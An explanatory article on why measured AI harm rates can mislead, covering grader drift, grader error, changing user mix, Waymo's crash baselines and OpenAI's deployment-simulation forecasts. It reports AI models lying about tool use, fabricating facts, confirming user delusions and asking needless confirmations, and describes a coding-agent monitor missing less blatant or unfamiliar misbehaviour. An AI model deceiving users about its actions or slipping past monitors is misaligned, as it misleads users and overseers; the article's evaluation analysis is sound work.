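In the experiment closest to safety grading, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and by the end they were rejecting more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than at the start.

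This kind of drift could hide progress in AI safety. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful and 200 borderline responses in every 1,000, and human graders flag all the harmful ones and 10% of the borderline ones, or 120 in total. A new model gives only 50 harmful responses and the same number of borderline ones. If the graders have become stricter and now flag 35% of the borderline responses, they will again flag 120 in total, and the harm rate will appear unchanged.

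But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most earlier research, mainly on visual search, found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which would exaggerate progress. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. Professional graders with written policies and regular feedback may therefore behave differently from Levari's students, so one cannot assume that human drift hides progress.

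A model grader that judges each response in a separate prompt cannot drift in this way while its weights and instructions stay the same, because it has no memory of earlier responses. It might drift if it judges many responses at once. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked models from three families to find the harmful sentences in long texts, and varied the proportion that were harmful. The models caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences when there were few of them, as people do in visual search. The share of flagged sentences that were harmful also fell, but this would happen with any imperfect grader with constant error rates, for the reason shown in the first table. Model graders can also pick up human drift if developers retrain them on new human labels.

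### Do a grader's errors cancel out?

A comparison between an old model and a new one might still be sound if the grader makes the same mistakes with both. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a grader's blind spots and biases cancel if they are the same before and after the drift, unless the drift falls entirely within a blind spot. Disposition drift is a change in a model's general tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down.

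Kaplan induced drift by training two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and used another model as the grader to classify their replies. To check the method, Kaplan sampled replies twice from each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about self-interest, the two samples differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Kaplan takes this "null test" as direct evidence that the grader's errors cancel.

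The null test shows that the method rarely finds a change where there is none. But both samples come from the same model, so the grader makes the same kinds of errors on each. The test therefore cannot show that the grader would make the same kinds of errors on two different models.

Even when a grader's error rates are the same in both measurements, its errors only partly cancel. Subtracting one apparent rate of harm from the other removes most of the false alarms, but leaves the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The comparison therefore has the right direction but understates the size of the change. The percentage reduction can also be much too small, as when a 50% fall in harm appeared as a 24% fall.

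Kaplan's classifier for medical answers is a fairly harmless example of an imperfect grader. On a set of known answers, it labelled every correct one as safe but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. It flagged 54% of the answers from a model trained only on harmful advice and answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the true share may be about 70%. Kaplan acknowledges that the reported rates are too low. If the classifier flags the same 77% of harmful answers from every model, the relative differences between models are unaffected.

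A grader's error rate can differ between models because models fail in different ways. This probably happened with GPT-5.5, whose high failure rate on hate prompts OpenAI traced to permitted translations. GPT-5.5 probably completed more of these translations than GPT-5.4 Thinking did, which gave the grader more chances to mark permitted responses as failures.

OpenAI suspects another such difference in its estimates from replayed ChatGPT conversations, where GPT-5.5 appeared to make up facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI believes that its process for removing personal details may cause false alarms, and that these may affect the two models differently. For example, a correct detail could look invented once the process has removed the passage it came from. OpenAI has said it will investigate. For now, the apparent increase is not good evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse.

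A grader's sensitivity can also change when models misbehave in different ways. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for misbehaviour by its coding agents. On 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severe, the monitor recognised the severity 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline transcripts it did so only 69% of the time. If a new model misbehaved equally often but less blatantly, the number of cases flagged as severe could fall by 29%. OpenAI also removed categories of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test it on unfamiliar kinds. With those categories removed, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. A model that fails in new ways may therefore look safer than one that fails in ways the grader's instructions cover.

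Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether errors cancel. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology exam questions, and two other models graded the answers without any correction. Fiedler compared the grades with the known correct answers.

| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 (percentage points) | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
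| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Separate human-style labels, refined by the grader | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both graders put the wrong model ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. They were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, because the formula divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which was small, and this magnified the effect of the difference between the models' error rates. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave intervals more than 90 percentage points wide. The method in the last row starts from the correct labels for a sample of each model's answers and uses the grader only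 to make the estimate more precise. It put the right model ahead but estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

These graders were unusually poor, and they were judging accuracy in biology rather than harm. They did better in mathematics, but the uncorrected grades were still wrong by about 4 to 5 points. Errors can also be nearly equal across models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that the grader understated the rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude and by 3.9 points for three other models. But that check included only 24 errors in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Evaluators have to check whether errors cancel for each grader and each pair of models.

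### Regrading old responses

When a grader changes, the simplest remedy is to run the new version on stored responses from older models. An early example of the need for this is Perspective API, a Google service that many researchers have used to score text for toxicity. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues reported that updates to the service had altered comparisons between models, because scores in older papers came from earlier versions. Anyone who still had the original responses could rescore them.

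Kaplan advises developers to keep every reply so that they can apply a better grader later. Kaplan had a second model rate the stored replies from 1 to 7, and the ratings mostly confirmed the original findings. Running the original classifier again on 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so about 1.5% disagreement is to be expected even when the grader has not changed. Storing separate labels for separate questions also helps. Mitra could report results under both definitions because the grader had recorded refusal and harm separately.

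Regrading applies one standard to both models, but the grader may still make different errors on each. Detecting this requires a human-labelled sample from each model in each period. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals.

When harm is rare, labelling a sample of the flagged responses takes much less work than labelling a random sample of everything. In the example at the start of this section, the grader flags 1,899 responses in a million. If people check 500 of these, they find that about 47% are harmful, which implies 900 in all. After the model improves, the grader flags 1,450, and people find that about 31% are harmful, which implies 450. The comparison shows the true reduction of 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. If the grader had improved instead of the model, people would find that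 64% of 1,400 flagged responses were harmful, which again implies 900, so the comparison would show no reduction.

This does not measure the harmful responses that the grader misses. The example has 100 of these among about 998,000 unflagged responses, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged responses would contain one on average. Checking responses that a different grader flags would find more of them, although both graders may miss some of the same ones.

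Human labels can also be biased. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model grader's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Developers can hide the verdict. They can also mix undated old responses into each new batch to detect drift like that in Levari's experiments. If people flag more of the old responses than they did originally, their standard has become stricter, and the developer can estimate by how much.

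## What happens when the people using the system change?

An overall harm rate is an average over many kinds of use, and some are much riskier than others. If the riskier kinds become more common, the average rises even when the model, the grader and the definition of harm stay the same. This composition effect can be large enough to make an improved system look worse.

### A safer model with a higher harm rate

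Suppose a developer sorts conversations with its chatbot into low-risk topics, such as recipes, and high-risk topics, such as self-harm. Over a year, the chatbot becomes twice as safe in both groups, but the high-risk share of conversations triples.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk conversations | 95% of use, 0.02% harmful | 85% of use, 0.01% harmful |
| High-risk conversations | 5% of use, 1.0% harmful | 15% of use, 0.5% harmful |
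| Overall harm rate | 0.069% | 0.0835% |

To get the overall rate, multiply each group's share of use by its harm rate and add the results:

Year one: 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 1.0% = 0.069%

Year two: 0.85 × 0.01% + 0.15 × 0.5% = 0.0835%

The chatbot's overall harm rate has risen by 21%, even though it is half as likely as before to give a harmful response to either kind of problem.

Standardisation removes the composition effect by recomputing the overall rate with a fixed mix of uses. With the year-one mix, the harm rate in year two would be 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.5% = 0.0345%, which is 50% lower than in year one.

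The standardised rate is the better guide to whether the model improved, but the raw rate shows how much harm now occurs, and it rose from 690 to 835 harmful conversations per million. A developer that published only the 50% fall would be right about its model but would leave out that harmful conversations had become more common.

### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the groups' own rates and a part due to the mix. If a group's share of use changes from s₁ to s₂ and its harm rate from r₁ to r₂, then

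change in overall rate = Σ ½(s₁ + s₂)(r₂ − r₁) + Σ ½(r₁ + r₂)(s₂ − s₁),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The first sum multiplies each group's change in harm rate by its average share. The second multiplies each group's change in share by its average harm rate. In the example, in percentage points:

| Group | Due to harm rates | Due to the mix of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.90 × (−0.01) = −0.009 | 0.015 × (−0.10) = −0.0015 |
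| High-risk | 0.10 × (−0.5) = −0.050 | 0.75 × 0.10 = +0.075 |
| Total | −0.059 | +0.0735 |

The improvement in the model lowered the overall rate by 0.059 percentage points, and the change in use raised it by 0.0735. Together they account for the rise of 0.0145 points, from 0.069% to 0.0835%.

Using averages is a convention. With the year-one mix, the model's improvement lowers the overall harm rate by 0.0345 points and the change in use raises it by 0.049. With the year-two mix, the improvement lowers it by 0.0835 points and the change in use raises it by 0.098, because halving the harm rate matters more when high-risk conversations are common. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between. There is therefore no single correct answer to how much of the change came from the users, but in this example both effects have the same direction in every version.

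### Which mix, and which groups?

The standardised harm rate falls by 50% with either year's mix, but only because the harm rate halved in both groups. Suppose instead that the low-risk rate halved while the high-risk rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. The standardised harm rate would then fall by 7% with the year-one mix and rise by 4% with the year-two mix, and a developer could choose whichever looks better. Publishing each group's harm rate and share of use prevents this, because readers can then apply any mix they like.

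Standardisation also corrects only for the groups that the developer records. Suppose that a fifth of the high-risk conversations in year one came from people in acute crisis, and that the model failed in 3% of these conversations and 0.5% of the rest, an average of 1.0%. If everyone in acute crisis then stopped using the chatbot, the high-risk harm rate would halve to 0.5% with no change in the model. A developer with only two groups would count this as an improvement, even after standardising.

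Finer groups reduce this problem, but each contains fewer conversations, so the harm rates become less precise. The method of assigning conversations to groups also matters. If a classifier reads the whole conversation, including the model's replies, a new model could change the size of the high-risk group just by answering differently. For example, users will mention suicide more often to a model that asks gently about their mood. Sorting conversations by the user's opening message avoids most of this but misses risks that emerge only later.

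### ChatGPT's changing users

User populations change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks ChatGPT's consumer service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but the gender gap narrowed greatly, and use grew faster in lower-income countries. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total, although work messages also increased.

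The shift towards personal use could have changed ChatGPT's harm rate even if the model stayed the same. If, for illustration, 0.01% of responses to work messages and 0.1% of responses to other messages were harmful, moving from 53% to 70% non-work use would raise the overall rate by 27%. The real effect depends on what the additional personal messages were about. "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while self-expression was a small share. "Non-work" is too broad to be a useful risk group because it includes both recipe questions and messages from people in despair.

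The study shows what a developer can learn about its users and where the records are weak. The researchers came from OpenAI's economic research team and Harvard. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, they used 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025 by logged-in adults with consumer accounts. They inferred gender from names and took ages from what users said about themselves. A harm rate standardised with these data would leave out teenagers and business users, and would place some people in the wrong age or gender group.

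OpenAI similarly warns that its October 2025 estimates of distress among users may change materially as the behaviour of its user population changes.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's research on its chatbot Claude shows how hard it can be to separate changes in users from changes in a model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a user's true values or what the user does afterwards.

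The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common kind rated severe was reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

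Signs of actual distortion were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people may never realise what happened or may not return to tell the chatbot.

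Potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. If ten percentage points of use moved from software development to relationships and lifestyle, and the rate within each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would therefore rise by at least 0.7 percentage points.

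Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to study the trend. Instead, they sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The sample ran from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers applied the same classifiers and definitions to every month, so a change of grader cannot explain the rise.

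A shift in topics explains some of the increase. The six topics with the highest rates all became more common in the sample. But the rates also rose within these topics, so the shift cannot be the only cause. Like standardisation, this within-topic comparison doesn't account for changes in who discusses each topic. The people who discuss relationships with Claude, for example, may have changed.

Signs of vulnerability among users also increased substantially. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. They suggest that users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

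The second explanation does not require new users. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation. Of these, 50 rate a disempowering conversation and 400 complain about basic failures such as broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, only 800 ratings remain. The share of disempowering conversations then rises from 5% to 6.25%, a relative increase of 25%, although their number has not changed.

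The definitions also depend partly on what users do. For example, severe distortion of value judgements means that the user systematically hands moral questions to the AI. More trusting users could raise this rate even if Claude's answers stayed the same. Severe distortion of reality is defined by what Claude says, so a trend in that category is better evidence about the model.

The sharp rise in mid-2025 came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase took several months, whereas an effect of the models alone should have appeared immediately. This is a good argument against the new models as the sole cause, but they may still have contributed, because users may need weeks to discover that a new model is more agreeable and to start confiding in it. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and the data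 don't support a stronger conclusion.

### When users respond to the system

A model can change who uses it and what they ask, but the calculations so far have assumed that it doesn't affect the mix of users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. If people enjoy having their suspicions confirmed, a more flattering model may attract more people who want this, or bring them back more often. Standardising to last year's mix would then leave some of the harm the model caused out of the comparison.

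A stricter model can drive users to a less safe product. Imagine that 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for help with something dangerous, and it gives 20 of them (2%) a harmful answer. After many refusals, half of them move to a rival product that answers harmfully 20% of the time. The first chatbot now gives 10 harmful answers and the rival gives 100. The first developer can report that its harmful answers have halved, although the total has risen from 20 to 110. Other users stay but learn to avoid the requests that the model refuses, or to word them so that it complies.

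Some of this adjustment may happen between model releases. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while one model was in service than they changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, so users were not the only possible cause. Still, a difference between the last month of an old model and the first month of a new one may not be entirely due to the new model.

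Developers can also change the mix by sending some conversations to a different model, as OpenAI did with sensitive conversations in 2025. This can protect users while making the figures for individual models very misleading. In the table below, a default model has the year-one harm rates from the first example, and a safer model has half those rates in each group. At first, 5% of the conversations on each model are high-risk. The developer then sends all the high-risk conversations to the safer model.

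| | Harmful conversations before rerouting | Harmful conversations after rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | 6,210 of 9,000,000 (0.069%) | 1,710 of 8,550,000 (0.020%) |
| Safer model | 345 of 1,000,000 (0.035%) | 2,595 of 1,450,000 (0.179%) |
| Both | 6,555 of 10,000,000 (0.066%) | 4,305 of 10,000,000 (0.043%) |

Neither model has changed, but the default model's harm rate falls by 71% because it no longer receives the difficult conversations. The safer model's rate rises fivefold and is now nine times the default model's, even though it is twice as safe with either kind of conversation. Only the bottom row shows the benefit to users, a 34% fall in the harm rate.

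Developers can hold the users fixed by replaying the same conversations with a new model or by assigning live users to models at random. They can do neither when comparing an AI model with something else, such as human drivers.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the most developed method of adjusting a safety comparison for differences in use. It publishes its crash data, mileage and calculations. It divides the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, so a larger fleet does not in itself raise the crash rate. It then compares this rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, calculated from police reports and official traffic estimates.

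Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which any airbag opened and 82% fewer with any injury. The injury figures by area are:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
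| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The overall baseline is a standardised rate. Multiplying each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there and adding the results shows that human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes over the same miles, compared with Waymo's total of about 182. A chatbot developer could similarly multiply the old model's harm rate for each kind of conversation by the number of those conversations the new model has, then compare the total with the new model's actual number of harmful conversations.

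The overall reduction still depends on where Waymo drives. The reduction is 68% in Phoenix and Los Angeles combined and 89% in the other three areas combined. If Waymo expanded mainly in Los Angeles, the overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove as well as before.

#### Adjusting for place and time

Risk also varies within a city. Waymo's passengers mostly want to travel in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often than they do elsewhere. In October 2024, Waymo therefore began to weight the human crash rate in each small area, of about half a square mile, by its own mileage there. Waymo (2025), in the release notes for its safety data, gives the effect on the human baseline:

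| Type of crash | Human baseline before, per million miles | Human baseline after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag opened | 1.45 | 1.71 | 18% |
| Any injury | 2.97 | 3.84 | 29% |
| Reported to police | 4.72 | 5.77 | 22% |

A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would have had 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers under the old baseline and 74% fewer under the new one. The new baseline is fairer, but anyone comparing Waymo's results from before and after October 2024 would mistake the change of method for safer driving. Waymo kept the unweighted comparison in its downloadable data, so outsiders can avoid this error.

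Crash rates also vary by time of day. Waymo says, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, that overnight driving makes up about four times as large a share of its fleet's miles as of the average human driver's. Waymo's public figures do not adjust for this, because the traffic data behind them are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made the adjustment in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using hourly traffic volumes from another source. On weekends between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average, depending on the type of crash. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall.

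Against this adjusted baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 88%. Waymo's current public figures also show an 82% reduction, but they cover a different period and different cities, so the match doesn't show that time of day makes no difference. Scanlon and colleagues work with Waymo, but they publish the adjustment's effect separately from the result, which makes the adjustment easier to judge.

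#### Other choices behind the baseline

Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust the baselines for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so if anything they probably understate its advantage.

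Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo's relative crash rate look about 1.8 times as high as it is.

Of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. Yet such collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human total, because other kinds fell much further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls faster than the overall rate. A type's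 growing share therefore does not show that its risk is growing. The same effect could have inflated the trend in Claude's feedback data.

#### What the comparison leaves out

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's safety advantage might look smaller against new cars with driver assistance. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. It had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore made only a small difference, though cars from those years are no longer new, and insurance claims may not follow the same pattern as police-reported crashes.

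Professional drivers might be a better baseline for a taxi service than the general public, but Waymo says no public data on them cover enough types of crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison in San Francisco using data on Uber and other ride-hail drivers, and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human baseline. Waymo's own baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That is appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

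Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. A count of crashes leaves out some harms, such as when a stopped taxi delays an ambulance without touching anything. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways, and it has no separate result for deaths.

The figures are also a poor measure of Waymo's own progress. Waymo pools all of its driverless miles, so its results combine many versions of the software. Its reported reduction in serious-injury crashes, compared with human drivers, rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 95% now. But the current figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty range is about 85% to 99%, so the rise is not evidence that the cars became safer. Recent cases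 may also be missing, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and some may not have arrived.

### Counts that depend on who reports

Waymo stopped publishing a comparison with human drivers for crashes with any property damage because the reporting rule changed. Until June 2025, American regulators required companies to report every driverless crash that caused any property damage. Companies must now report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries only in some circumstances, such as when the driverless car hits another vehicle. No data on human drivers follow the same rule. The serious types of crash remain comparable because companies must still report all of them.

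Reports of AI-generated child abuse material are much harder to interpret. In the United States, companies report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. The number of reports linked to generative AI has risen steeply, partly because of changes in reporting. The law requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to search, so the total depends on how many companies search and how thoroughly.

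Suppose ten companies each send 1,000 AI-related reports a year. An eleventh company then scans the data it uses to train AI models, finds copies of old photographs and sends 90,000 reports. The total rises tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, although nobody has generated any more images. Removing the photographs from the training data is valuable, but the increase in reports comes from more searching rather than more abuse of AI.

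Unlike Waymo's crashes, these reports have no obvious denominator. The number of AI users would not work, because one person can produce thousands of images and many images never reach a company that looks for them. A more useful series would follow the same companies from year to year and count newly generated images, attempts to make them, and older material in training data separately. Even then, a company that improved its detection would appear to have a growing problem.

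## Can the users be held fixed while the model changes?

There are two ways to hold the users fixed. One is to replay recorded conversations with the new model, which can be done before release and exposes nobody to it, but the people in the recordings can't react to its answers. The other is to randomly assign live users to the old or the new model, which captures their reactions but can detect harm only after it has happened to real people.

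### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call the replay method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random from the current model's traffic. Keep each one up to a user's message and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
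4. Freeze the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

The notation r(X→Y) means the harm rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) means the harm rate in X's own traffic after release. GPT-5.4's predecessor in the study was GPT-5.2, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4→5.2) and the actual result is r(5.4). Both rates are shares of responses because the graders judge only the last response in each conversation.

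A better way to test whether GPT-5.4 is safer than GPT-5.2 is to compare r(5.4→5.2), where GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's users, with r(5.2→5.2), where GPT-5.2 answers those users a second time. The prefixes come from the same traffic, so a change in users cannot explain the difference. Unlike standardisation, replay keeps everything about the prefixes the same.

A replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies. Suppose a new model flatters the user a little more with each answer and endorses a delusion in its tenth. In a replay, it would write the tenth answer after nine less flattering ones from the old model, and might never endorse the delusion. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a small trial could easily miss a rare problem of this kind.

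### How accurate were the forecasts?

The 1.3 million conversations in the study date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered forecasts of its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts in April, after improving the method but before looking at the production results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

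The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

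Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's challenge sets did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Replay's one error was the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which the challenge set also missed. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including those without a challenge set, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

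Saturation accounts for part of the gap between the two methods. Three of the challenge sets' six errors were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the sets could only predict no change. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenge sets in 7 of 10.

Overall, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had hypothesised. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts that later occurred. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined the average. Replay scored much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts.

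The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across three releases, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that rates don't change. Both methods had the same typical error, a factor of about 1.5.

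Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. A developer who sees a predicted halving therefore can't tell whether it is one of the more reliable forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reported the 92% figure but not replay's failure to beat the no-change forecast.

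Replay predicted the rates of disallowed content better than the challenge sets did (p = 0.047), but this is weak evidence. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the challenge sets' forecasts look worse, which raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They do not treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that the rate would fall 85% from its level in GPT-5.2's real traffic, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Replay can still help discover such behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is only one fairly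 common behaviour, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Does the error come from the users or the simulation?

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the replay differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release.

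| Error | Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4→5.4) | The conversations |
| Environment | r(5.4→5.4) and r(5.4) | The replay and the live product |
| Total | r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4) | Both |

The total error is the product of the other two:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

Suppose GPT-5.4's actual rate of misbehavior is 30 per 100,000, but its rate is 15 in replays of its own conversations and 18 in replays of GPT-5.2's. The replay environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by a fifth, so the forecast is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the actual rate. The two errors partly cancel, as they sometimes did in the study.

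The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. It is encouraging that these errors came mostly from the environment, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will behave.

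But a factor of 2.5 is still large compared with most claims of progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in conversations alone could make one kind of misbehaviour appear 60% less common or two and a half times as common. Not all of that change is due to the users, because the prefixes also contain earlier replies from different models.

### How much do rates vary while one model is in service?

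Williams and colleagues used weekly figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between models. This was true at the median, but for the largest variations, the changes between models were bigger.

Chance must also contribute to this variation, along with changes in the users and OpenAI's adjustments to the product. The GPT-5.1 sample contains about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a steady rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur about five times a week, and the highest of the four weekly counts would usually be at least double the lowest.

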